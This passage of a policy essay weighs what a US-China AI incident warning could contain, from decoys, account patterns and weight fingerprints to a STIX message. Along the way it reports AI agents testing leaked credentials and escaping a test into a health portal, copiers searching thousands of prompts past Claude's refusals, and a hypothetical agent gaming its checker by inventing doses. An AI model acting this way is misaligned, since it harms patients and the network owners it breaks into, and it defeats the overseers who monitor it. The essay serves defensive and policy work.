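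Agents that test everything they find should be especially vulnerable to decoys. OpenAI's agents discovered 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and checked that the accounts worked before sharing them. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, also tested stolen credentials before using or selling them, according to Anthropic. If one in ten credentials on a hospital's network is a decoy and an intruder tries them at random, the chance of avoiding every decoy is 23% after 14 attempts (0.9^14) and 1% after 44. A careful intruder would try fewer, but defenders can make the decoys look more valuable than the real ones.

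The evidence that decoys would have worked in July is mostly argument. Cox, whose company Tracebit sells decoys, names a product that could have raised an alarm at each of 11 stages of the incident, but he did not test any of them against the agents. The SANS Institute's article recommends decoys because agents cannot easily distinguish them from real systems, but its author also helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's paper, so the two recommendations are not independent.

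OpenAI, which had more direct experience, came to a similar view. Cox quotes its speakers at the Black Hat security conference as saying that decoys make agents uncertain and that "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker". OpenAI is adding decoy alarms to its own research systems. Tracebit also suggests planting text that triggers an AI model's safeguards, so that the agent stops. That would probably fail in the hospital case, because the criminals have trained the stolen model not to refuse.

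A could warn B by describing what the criminals look for. If they always search a hospital machine for the password to its backup system, each hospital in B could plant its own fake backup password. A's own decoys would not help B, because they work only where A has planted them, and a shared list of them could leak and help the criminals avoid them. The warning would reveal little about how A detected the group or how the group stole the model, and it would remain useful after the criminals changed their servers and programs, as long as they still wanted the backups.

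### What the model's provider can see

Unlike victims, a company whose model attackers use over the internet can see the instructions the attackers type, the accounts they use and, in some cases, the model's reasoning, which is the working it writes before answering. OpenAI now has software that reads this reasoning during training and testing and alerts staff to signs of cheating or attempts to get around security. OpenAI says the current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this assessment of its own software in hindsight and gives no false-alarm rate. Hospitals could not use this signal, and B's companies could not learn from any signature which training practices had encouraged the behavior.

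Account patterns are easier to pass on. Anthropic used them to find companies that were copying Claude through distillation. Since February 2026, it has accused seven Chinese companies of doing this through networks of fraudulent accounts. The figures here come from Anthropic's descriptions of four of these companies.

| Company | Requests and period | Accounts | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
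| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million on its busiest day | More than 3,500 | Up to about 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 in 10 days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 in 20 days | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | Fewer than 6 |

The averages assume that all the accounts were active throughout, which may not be true. Even so, a limit on requests per account might catch Zhipu but would miss Moonshot, whose average account was no busier than an ordinary person's. Anthropic therefore looks for metadata that connects accounts to the same proxy service, which resells access and hides the real customer. It then tries to identify the organization behind the network before acting.

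Banning one account network did not stop Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's networks also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a list of a proxy service's accounts could help another provider find several of the service's customers at once. Providers also have a reason to share their findings because copiers can move between them. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which it considered less well protected. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement already gives Anthropic, Google and OpenAI a way to share such threat information.

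An account blocklist can also harm victims. Criminals often use stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid model, so a listed account may belong to the company they stole from. One political hacker in Anthropic's report used only stolen keys for a month, mixing his requests with those of the keys' owners. A should tell B whether each account belongs to an attacker or a victim, because a victim needs a new key, while an attacker's account should be closed.

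### Families of harmful prompts

Providers can also look for the prompts themselves. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. Anyone who knew the exact wording could block it, but Alibaba could then change a word to get around the block. A rule for a family of prompts would cover any request with the same purpose, such as making the model reveal its reasoning. Anthropic describes another prompt from that family, in which the copier asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

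Attackers can search for prompts that such a rule misses. One company sent Anthropic more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the company then used the ones that worked on a larger scale. If a filter stopped 99.9% of 12,000 attempts, 12 would still get through. The search was also a signal to Anthropic, since few honest customers try thousands of ways to do one forbidden thing.

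A loses that signal if it gives its filter to B. Anyone in B who obtained the filter could test prompts against it privately until one passed, and A would never see the failed attempts. Sending the harmful prompts as embeddings would not solve this, because a recipient can often recover much of the text. A could instead describe the family in a sentence and let B's companies train their own filters. The description would show outsiders what to try on A's models, so A should not send it until its own companies have blocked the technique.

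### What these signals reveal about monitoring

Anthropic's report shows how closely the company can examine what users do. It describes one user who uploaded surveillance video of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, China, and another whose requests exposed passwords for a Russian government database. Both thought they were using Moonshot's or DeepSeek's models, but according to Anthropic, the two companies had secretly passed their requests to Claude. A foreign government reading the report learns that an American company has seen some of its officials' data and can recognize what it is.

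Exact counts reveal more, because the accused company can compare them with its own records. Anthropic says it observed over 151 million requests to Claude from Alibaba between May and July. Alibaba would know roughly how many it sent if the accusation is right. If it sent 200 million, for example, it could work out that Anthropic missed about a quarter of them, then compare dates and accounts to see which methods went unnoticed. An exact figure such as 770,609 for Zhipu may even identify the software that Anthropic detected. Anthropic withholds the metadata that connects the accounts, which would be more useful to a company copying Claude than the totals.

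A's company receives none of the hospital attackers' prompts, but if the same people had accounts with it before the theft, it may have useful records. A could send B the payment details and proxy services the attackers used. Evidence that B's own companies had copied A's models is better left out of this message, because it would not protect a hospital and could make the warning look like an accusation.

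## When is an artifact enough, and when is the cause needed?

In the hospital case, A can give B addresses, a patch, a weight fingerprint, login patterns and payment details, and B's hospitals can use all of them without learning how the thieves stole the model. Other incidents would leave B much less protected. An artifact is enough without an explanation if four conditions hold:

- The danger comes from outside the receiver, which can therefore keep it out or remove it.
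- The danger leaves a trace that stays the same for long enough to be useful.
- The receiver can see the trace with the records and equipment it has.
- The remedy works for people who do not understand it.

A 2017 ransomware outbreak met all four conditions, but a 2018 airliner fault did not, and the warning about that fault failed to prevent a second crash.

### How one domain stopped WannaCry

WannaCry began encrypting files and demanding ransoms around the world on the morning of May 12, 2017. By the afternoon it had hit health service computers across Britain. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, got a copy from a colleague and ran it on a test machine. In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he recalls that it tried to contact an unregistered internet domain, so he registered it. He routinely registered domains used by malicious programs to count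 infected machines and help warn their owners. The registration cost £8.50, according to TechCentral.

Hutchins had stopped the outbreak without knowing it. WannaCry tried to contact the domain before encrypting anything, and it shut down if it got an answer.

The program came from outside its victims' networks. Its trace was stable because its code contained a single fixed domain, whereas some malicious programs keep generating new ones. Infected machines contacted the domain, so Hutchins's servers could record their addresses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the FBI and the security organization ShadowServer then helped notify victims.

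The remedy also worked before anyone understood it, and the first explanation was wrong. An employee who examined the code told Hutchins that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Hutchins checked by running the program again. It did nothing while his test machine could reach the domain, but it encrypted his files when he cut off access. The domain stopped the program regardless of why its creators had included it. Some people thought they had built in a way to stop the program if something went wrong. Hutchins came to believe that they were trying to detect researchers' test machines, some of which answer every request, even for domains that do not exist.

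Defenders did need one instruction, which was not to block the domain. A hospital that treated it as an ordinary indicator of compromise and blocked it would have let the ransomware encrypt its files, as happened in Hutchins's second test. A can withhold the cause of an incident, but it has to tell B what to do with each artifact.

Hutchins warned that registering the domain stopped only this version, since anyone could remove the check and release the program again. Lasting protection came from Microsoft's existing patch, which the company extended to old versions of Windows such as XP. The patch is also an artifact, because a hospital could install it without knowing anything about the flaw.

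### The warning about the 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, so software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

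Nine days later the US aviation regulator, the FAA, sent airlines an emergency order, *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018). The order identified the trigger, a single sensor reading too high, and listed nine signs that pilots might notice, but it did not mention MCAS. Under the order, pilots were to follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, meaning a tail surface that moves when nobody has commanded it to. The procedure includes switching off the stabilizer's electric controls. The FAA described the order as interim action and gave airlines three days to put the new pages in their flight manuals. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) estimates the cost at one hour of work, or $85, for each of 45 American aircraft.

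The FAA named MCAS in a draft and then deliberately deleted it, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Stephen Dickson, the agency's head, later explained that the system's role in the crash was still unclear at the time. Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS, so a new name might have confused a crew in an emergency. The agency wanted pilots to recognize a runaway stabilizer "instead of attempting to troubleshoot MCAS." This is a good argument for leaving out a cause, and it doesn't depend on secrecy.

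Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told the committee that the order left pilots without an adequate understanding of how MCAS used the sensor, and that it required no training. She also thought the long list of signs did not clearly identify this fault, which looked different to pilots from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. One of the nine signs was an alert that the sensors disagreed, and the committee found that this alert was inoperative on more than 80% of the MAX fleet.

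The remedy was also demanding for pilots. Boeing had assumed they would respond to the fault within four seconds, but the committee cites a doctoral study concluding that startled pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities.

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board. The order's failure to name MCAS probably doesn't explain the crash, because Boeing had sent airlines a description of the system on November 10, 2018, three days after the order, after many of them asked for it.

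Investigators disagree about how much the missing explanation mattered. The House committee's staff concluded that leaving out MCAS deprived pilots of important information. Ethiopia's investigators found that crews lacked MCAS documentation, but the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, called this finding misleading because airlines had received Boeing's description four months before the crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* gives the Ethiopian report's probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. The NTSB accepted that MCAS was part of the accident but, according to FlightGlobal, argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. France's investigators, the BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopians about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's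 performance. National interests may have played a part, since the Ethiopians were judging their own country's airline and the Americans an American manufacturer.

Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that after the first crash, regulators in Ethiopia and elsewhere ordered airlines to pass Boeing's instructions on to pilots but did not require formal training. By March 2019, airlines had both the instructions and a description of the cause, and a second crew still lost control. The case is therefore weak evidence that naming MCAS in November would have saved the second aircraft, and better evidence that a remedy is unreliable when people must first diagnose a fault among several alarms. An explanation would have helped mainly if crews had also practiced using it.

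The danger was also inside the airlines' own aircraft, so they could not block it the way a hospital blocks a hostile address. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, which replaced the emergency order, required new flight control software, new procedures, wiring changes and a sensor test. The corrected software protects crews whether or not they understand the original error.

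### Five kinds of AI incident

AI incidents meet the four conditions to very different degrees.

| Incident in A | Where the danger to B is | Trace that B can look for | Remedy B can use unexplained | What B still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Servers the thieves control | A weight fingerprint, where cloud companies can read the files | Shut down the server | The storage fault, which B's AI companies may share |
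| Criminals misuse a model | Outside B's networks | Addresses for a few days, and the use of stolen credentials for longer | Patch, block and replace passwords | Very little, for a hospital |
| Someone poisons a component that both countries use | Already installed in B | The exact version | Replace it | What the component did while installed |
| An AI agent escapes from a test | In A's laboratory and any network it has entered | Addresses and stolen credentials | Replace the credentials while A stops the agent | Why it escaped, if B runs similar tests |
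| A common training practice produces harmful behavior | In B's own models | Nothing specific to A's model | None | Almost everything |

The hospital case combines weight theft with criminal misuse, so artifacts protect B's hospitals much better than they protect its AI companies. The companies need to know about the storage fault, but A may be able to help them without admitting which fault it had. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests that rivals could develop common standards for protecting weights while keeping their own security measures confidential. If a standard ruled out the kind of storage that let the thieves in, a company in B that followed it would be safe from the same theft.

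A poisoned software component leaves an unusually reliable trace. Suppose someone hides malicious code in version 4.2 of a free program that thousands of hospitals use to run AI models. The attacker cannot alter the copies hospitals have already installed, so a version number and file hash will find them all. Replacing the program stops the code from doing further harm, but if the code had been copying passwords, B also has to replace those. A's warning therefore has to mention the passwords, even if it leaves out how the code got into the program.

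If the component is a collection of training text instead of a program, deleting it does not help much, because models already trained on it keep what they learned. Without explaining the cause, A could advise B to retrain every model that used the collection, but retraining a large model could cost millions of dollars. If A revealed that the poisoned text made models obey a certain phrase, B could test each model for that phrase and retrain only those that responded. If A withheld the cause, B would face a larger bill and might ignore the warning instead of paying it.

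When an agent escapes, A has the best remedy because it can switch the agent off. B mostly needs to know which systems the agent entered and which credentials it took. VOA, the US government broadcaster, reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so even allies may need this kind of warning. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that she divides AI incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks. B will respond very differently to the two, and it cannot tell from a list of addresses which one happened. A should therefore state that the agent escaped by accident, although B may not believe it.

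### When the fault is in B's own models

Suppose a company in A trains an AI agent to keep hospitals' medication charts. During training, a checking program rewards charts with fewer gaps, so the agent learns to fill gaps with invented doses. A pharmacist in A discovers this when the charts show more doses than the pharmacy supplied. Investigators trace the problem to the checking program, which looked for gaps but never compared the charts with the pharmacy's stock.

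A company in B has trained its own agent with a similar checking program. A could send B a fingerprint of A's model, a list of the agent's accounts and a signature for the wording of its invented entries. Even if all three worked perfectly, B would find nothing, because its hospitals do not use A's model. B's agent would keep inventing doses, worded differently from A's. Officials in B might even take the lack of matches as proof that their patients were safe.

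Any artifact that identifies A's model is useless against a model that B trained itself, so a better signature would not solve the problem. A rule that looked for the behavior in any model, for example by looking for charts that disagree with stock records, would work, but it would already describe what went wrong.

### Naming a condition without explaining it

A can send something between a signature and a full explanation by naming a condition that B should test for or avoid. The FAA's emergency order did this by giving the trigger, the signs and the steps to take without identifying the system responsible. For the medication agent, A could choose among three messages.

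| What A tells B | What B can do | What B learns about A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare a sample of charts with pharmacy stock | Find out whether its own agent invents doses | That an agent in A invented doses |
| Do not rely on automatic scores alone when training agents to keep records | Change its training before the next model | Roughly where A's training went wrong |
| The checking program counted gaps but ignored the stock records | Repair its own checking program | How a company in A scores its agents |

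Comparing charts takes B little effort and reveals little about A. If 2% of charts contain an invented dose, checking 150 random charts gives B a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98^150). B could then withdraw the agent, although its engineers would still have to work out the cause.

The advice about automatic scores reveals more. Suppose B's engineers know only that the agent invents doses. If they can think of 40 possible causes and need a week to test each, they would find the right one after about 20 weeks on average. If the advice narrows the list to five, they would need about three weeks.

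In this case, A has no reason to mind saving B those 17 weeks, because nobody in B wants a model that invents doses. A would mind if the cause were a training practice that makes a model good at breaking into networks, because B's intelligence services might want to copy it. The risk to A of naming a condition therefore depends less on how much B learns than on whether B would want to reproduce the cause. A should be most cautious when B needs the cause for safety and also wants it for other reasons.

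Some causes fall into both categories. Bucknall and colleagues point out that safety techniques can also improve a model's performance, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. They also describe how testers bring out a model's full abilities, for example by telling it to "think step by step." That instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some models. If a warning includes exact instructions for testing a dangerous ability, B could use them to improve that ability.

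The same researchers compare four areas in which rivals might work together on AI safety. They consider whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. They judge verification and protocols less risky than shared computing infrastructure and evaluations. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its training used. Protocols are written rules and good practice, and evaluations are tests of what models can do.

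Protocols are relatively safe because they mostly write down what both sides already know. A warning that points B to a published rule would reveal only that A had trouble with that rule. A test for a tendency, such as inventing doses, is closer to the tests for false or biased content that Bucknall and colleagues consider less sensitive. A test of hacking ability, however, could require A to reveal what it knows about attacks. These are researchers' judgments about joint research in general, not measurements. For incidents, Bucknall and colleagues mainly propose that countries agree on what counts as one and what information they should share about it.

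A might try to reduce leakage further by hiding the important condition in a long checklist. If B received 50 items and A's problem concerned only one, B would not know which. But if each item took two days to check, B would need 100 days instead of two, and it might never start. Endsley similarly complained that the FAA's order gave pilots a long list of nine possible signs, which did not help them identify the fault quickly.

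Naming a condition also invites questions. Boeing did not mention MCAS in its bulletin to airlines on November 6, 2018, but explained the system four days later under pressure from customers. Within two more days, American and foreign newspapers were writing about it. B cannot apply the same pressure because it is not A's customer, but its engineers will ask why they should stop relying on automatic scores. Before sending the warning, A should decide how much it will answer, because a refusal after several helpful answers would show B which question came closest to the secret.

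### The case for sending only artifacts

People who would send only artifacts can cite both the ransomware outbreak and the airliner. Early explanations are often wrong. If Hutchins had believed his employee's first account, he might have given up the domain and let the ransomware start again. The FAA did not yet know how MCAS had contributed to the first crash. A can send the cause later, but it cannot take back an explanation it has already sent.

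A sender that has issued a quick fix may also feel less pressure to finish the investigation. The House committee found that the FAA did not begin its first detailed analysis of MCAS until January 2019, and the draft report was still under review when the second aircraft crashed. The emergency order was meant to be interim but was still the main protection four months later. A could reduce this risk by putting an expiry date on its warning, after which it has to send B something better or explain the delay.

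However, artifacts alone cannot warn B about faults in B's own models. A warning about those must describe the faulty behavior or the condition that produces it, which is more than an artifact.

### The case for sharing causes

The argument for sharing the causes of safety problems is that A has no other way to protect itself from B's models. A can repair its own medication agent, but not an agent that B trains badly and that later breaks into networks in A. After talks in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, three Americans, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), argued in *Ahead of Beijing* that neither the United States nor China can manage alone the risks of AI systems becoming too autonomous and capable for people to oversee or correct. They wrote that "common cause on those risks is not a concession." They were calling for regular dialogue, not disclosure of root causes, but their reasoning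 applies to any cause that both countries' laboratories share.

An explanation of this kind is also easier to check than a blocklist. B can test A's account of the checking program by training two small agents, one with a program that looks only for gaps and one with a program that also consults stock records, and seeing which invents doses. A positive result would give B its own evidence, though a negative result would not prove A wrong, because the small agents might not behave like a large one.

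A partial precedent dates from the early 1960s, when, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. The danger was inside the Soviet arsenal, where no American detector could have found it. Both sides benefited from preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. The United States shared a safeguard rather than the cause of an incident, and A could do the same by giving B the design of a better checking program.

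AI is a harder case because a safeguard often improves the product too. A nuclear lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but a better checking program may make an agent both safer and more useful, and B's company might then sell that agent in competition with A's. A's government would have to decide whether preventing an accident was worth the commercial loss.

### The case for sharing nothing

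Opponents of any sharing point out that every warning gives something away, even if it contains only artifacts such as signatures and patches. According to VOA, President Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, said that China remains close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. If A regularly sends good warnings, it could also end up paying for B's safety work, while B spends less on its own investigators and more on building stronger models.

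Whether this argument succeeds depends on how much harm would come back to A. Let *p* be the chance that the danger spreads from B to A, *H* the harm it would do there, *r* the share of that harm a warning would prevent, and *L* the cost of whatever the warning reveals. A warning benefits A if

*r* × *p* × *H* > *L*

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the hospital attackers use machines in B to do another $500 million of damage in A, and a warning would prevent half of it. The warning is then worth $50 million to A, so A should send it if the leakage costs less than that. If the medication agent in B could harm only patients in B, *p* would be close to zero, and under the formula A would usually stay silent. But the formula leaves out the lives of those patients, which most people would count, and the chance that B will warn A in return.

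Nobody can estimate *L* well, so two officials who agree about everything else could still disagree about whether to issue a warning. But for some artifacts, such as a patch that is already public, *L* is almost zero, so withholding them would protect no important secret.

### What companies already publish

The choice between sending an artifact and explaining the cause may matter less if companies publish the causes of their incidents anyway. OpenAI and Hugging Face both did so after the July attack, and B's engineers can read their accounts. For incidents like that one, A's government would lose nothing by sending B the published explanation and pointing out the part that applied to B's laboratories.

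But companies choose what to publish and when. OpenAI published its full account more than a month after the attack. During a similar delay, B would be training models, perhaps with the same bad practice. A company that has lost its weights has good reason not to disclose the storage fault until it has repaired every server. A military laboratory might never publish anything.

A government could respond by discouraging companies from publishing causes that would help a rival. In the medication case, that would keep the explanation from B, but also from every other company in A that trains agents with the same kind of checking program.

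## What could a US-China warning made of artifacts contain?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Two months later, neither government appeared to have published a format for the warnings, so it is unclear whether they would include artifacts, explanations or only a phone call.

### What the two governments have agreed

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20 and that the proposal left out US controls on chip exports. Xi Jinping arrived in Washington three days later. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that, at the end of his visit, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate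 dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. China confirmed both the next day. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) adds that the next round of the dialogue would be in November.

Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) pointed out that the White House did not specify how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or which incidents would call for its use. China's foreign ministry added little. At a September 28 press conference described in Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a reporter suggested that the arrangement reflected American thinking, because Washington preferred a narrow deal on safety and warnings while Beijing had favored broader multilateral cooperation. The ministry's spokesman answered that China was willing to keep talking through the new dialogue but wanted the United Nations to remain the main forum.

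In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations on November 10, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and he expected them to also exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

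Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that details of the channel were due in the coming days. The Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, and Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Press reports of the meeting did not say the channel had opened.

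### A proposal for a narrow channel

The most detailed public proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, came out after the two presidents' May summit in Beijing. It provisionally recommends a voluntary channel for factual, technical information about urgent incidents. Neither side would use the channel to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about how to govern AI, and incidents that one state clearly blames on the other would go through other channels.

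Karson and Koh consider the existing lines inadequate. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. They therefore recommend a channel with civilian hosts and regular messages between emergencies, so that staff know how to use it.

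On the American side, they suggest that the State Department lead, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with the companies that build the most advanced models. On the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Washington may choose differently. Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report in July that Bessent would lead the American delegation to the AI talks.

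A ban on exchanging intelligence only partly protects sensitive information, because an address alone can still expose a secret source. Officials would have to decide whether the ban covered such addresses.

The institute has also proposed a place to discuss causes. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterward. They model it on the two militaries' regular talks about safety at sea. Under this plan, A could send B artifacts within a day and leave discussion of the cause until the review, when A would know more and would have had time to repair the flaw.

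### Which incidents would count?

There are three public descriptions of an incident suitable for a warning. Before the September summit, Bessent mentioned uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. In November he spoke of serious incidents involving the sender's own models. Karson and Koh propose any single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Some incidents fit one of these descriptions but not another.

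| Incident | Bessent's examples before the summit | Sender's own model | Karson and Koh's definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals attack hospitals with a model stolen in A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals attack hospitals with a free model from a third country | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent escapes from a test in A and probes a foreign website | Yes | Yes | Probably not, if nobody is in danger |
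| Hospital agents in A invent doses on medication charts | Doubtful | Yes, if it counts as serious | Doubtful, because the harm builds slowly |

The medication agent incident is the one whose cause B most needs to know, and also the one most likely to fall outside the channel. Karson and Koh deliberately exclude slow-developing problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, because they call for sustained work instead of an emergency response. That is reasonable for an emergency line, but information about training faults would then need another route, such as Godek and Elmgren's routine exchanges.

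The two governments could also disagree about which incidents call for a warning, because their announcements use different terms. According to Yeni Safak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, the White House said both countries would use the term "super intelligence" for applicable technologies. Xinhua's announcement refers to "AI-related incidents". An American official might decide that software for filling in charts is not superintelligence and send nothing, while a Chinese official reading the Chinese announcement would have expected a warning.

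### The hospital warning as a message

Let A and B be the US and China, in either order. Suppose the attacks on hospitals in A began on March 3 and will reach B on March 13. A sends its warning on March 4.

A warning could use Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a standard format for threat data maintained by the standards body OASIS. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing program uses it, so many American organizations already have equipment that can read it. A STIX message consists of labeled records. An Indicator record holds a pattern to search for, such as ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.24', and the date it becomes valid. The sender can add an expiration date and a confidence score from 0 to 100. A Sighting record gives the first and last times someone saw the pattern.

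The last column of the table gives rough estimates based on how quickly the criminals could respond.

| Field | What A could write | STIX record | How long it stays useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Sent March 4, 09:00 UTC. Search records back to February 1. | Creation time | A few weeks, until hospitals have searched |
| Type of incident | Criminals are using a stolen AI model to break into hospitals and lock patient records. | Incident | Until A closes the case |
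| Weights | 723 tensor hashes, with a fingerprint available on request | File hashes, but no standard record for a fingerprint | Possibly no time for the hashes, months for the fingerprint |
| Network indicators | Seven server addresses, with the date A last saw each | Indicator and Sighting | Days for blocking, months for searching old records |
| Accounts | Email addresses that rented the servers, each marked as an attacker's or a victim's | User Account and Email Address | Days to weeks |
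| Mitigation | Install the repaired hospital software. Until then, refuse appointment requests from the internet. | Course of Action | Years for the patch, days for the temporary measure |
| Expiry date | Stop blocking the addresses on March 11. A will update this message by March 18. | End date on each Indicator | Until the dates pass |
| Contact | A duty desk that answers day and night | Identity | Until the staff or number changes |

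STIX 2.1, the current version of the format, handles addresses well, but it was designed for conventional cyberattacks. Its Incident record contains little more than a name and a description, and its Course of Action record contains only prose that a person has to read. A and B would need to agree on an extension for weight fingerprints.

### Time and type of incident

B's hospitals use the first field to decide how far back to search. If A gave the date of the first attack, B could work out how long A took to respond. A can avoid revealing this by giving only a start date for the search, set well before any activity it has seen. Hospitals can search only as far back as their records go. One that deletes its records after two weeks could search back only to February 18 on the day the message arrives, and would miss anything the criminals did earlier.

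The type of incident determines whom B calls. B would contact its cloud companies about a "stolen AI model" and its health ministry about "hospitals." Mentioning the stolen model also confirms that a company in A has lost its weights, which A might prefer to keep quiet. A could send the hospitals' part of the message first, then the weights field once it had decided how much to admit. B might resent the delay when it learned of the theft.

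Karson and Koh's rule against attribution is a small problem here, because A has good reason to say that it blames criminals and not B's government. If both sides agreed in advance to use the channel only for incidents that neither blamed on the other, using it would show that A didn't blame B's government. The agreement would also limit the damage if A was wrong about the criminals, since A would have made no formal statement about who was responsible.

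### The weights

B's cloud companies can compare the tensor hashes with files they can read. A fingerprint is more likely to find the retrained copy, but it also raises more false alarms.

Suppose B's cloud companies host 20,000 models that customers uploaded after the theft. A fingerprint with a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly match about 200 of them. If the companies first tested only the models from 30 suspicious accounts, with one model per account, they would expect fewer than one false match. The accounts field therefore makes the weights field much more useful.

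Both would reveal a little about the model's design. B could also mistake a lack of matches for proof that the model was not in B, so A should state in the message that only a match is informative.

### Addresses and accounts

Blocking the addresses may achieve little. Suppose the criminals replace three in ten of their servers every day. After *n* days, the expected number of A's seven addresses still in use is

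7 × 0.7^*n*

This gives 4.9 after one day and 0.3 after nine, when the attacks reach B. Searching old records is more promising, because the group may have scouted B's hospitals from the same servers in February. A should therefore set the starting date on each Indicator to February 1. If the end date is March 11, equipment that automatically deletes expired entries will remove them before a slow hospital has searched its records, so A needs to give one end date for blocking and a later one, perhaps in June, for searching.

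If A discovers that an address belongs to a legitimate service, it can mark the record as revoked, and equipment that follows the standard will stop using the record. That works only if B's hospitals still receive updates from the channel, and not if they rely on a list that someone copied into an email.

Account details stay useful longer than network addresses if the criminals reuse an email address or payment method. They also point B's cloud companies directly to customers those companies can investigate. However, sharing account details reveals that a cloud company in A is helping A's government, and hashing them would hide little.

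This field is the easiest for a government to abuse. B might list the accounts of exiled critics in its own warnings, hoping that companies in A would close them. Those companies would see only an email address and the word "attacker". Each side should therefore look into the accounts the other lists, but close one only after finding evidence in its own records.

### Mitigation, expiry date and contact

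The mitigation is the most useful field for hospitals that use the same software. A should name the affected product and versions so that hospitals with a different program can move on to the other fields. The patch reveals nothing new if it is already public. A should also say when hospitals can lift the temporary measure.

An expiry date for the whole message, unlike the dates on individual addresses, would help B interpret A's silence. If A promised an update by March 18, B could interpret silence after that date as a failure by A instead of as good news. STIX has no standard field for such a date, so A would have to write it in the description. The date would also give B some indication of how quickly A expects the criminals to adapt. B might wrongly drop every precaution on March 18, including the patch, unless A made clear that the patch did not expire.

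The contact lets B ask whether an address is still active, and A learns from the questions what worries B. Both sides need someone on duty and a way to verify that messages are genuine. If the criminals could imitate A, they might tell B's hospitals to block the address that carries laboratory results, or to install a "repaired" version of the software containing their own code. The two governments would need to exchange digital signing keys before any incident.

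B could also send records back. A Sighting record showing that one of the addresses had contacted a hospital in B would help A follow the group, and B could use STIX's Opinion record to state how far it agrees with what A sent. Washington and Beijing proposed this kind of feedback for their malware exchanges in 2016. But A would also learn from the Sighting that someone had broken into a hospital in B, and roughly when, so B might prefer to report monthly totals.

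### What each side needs at home

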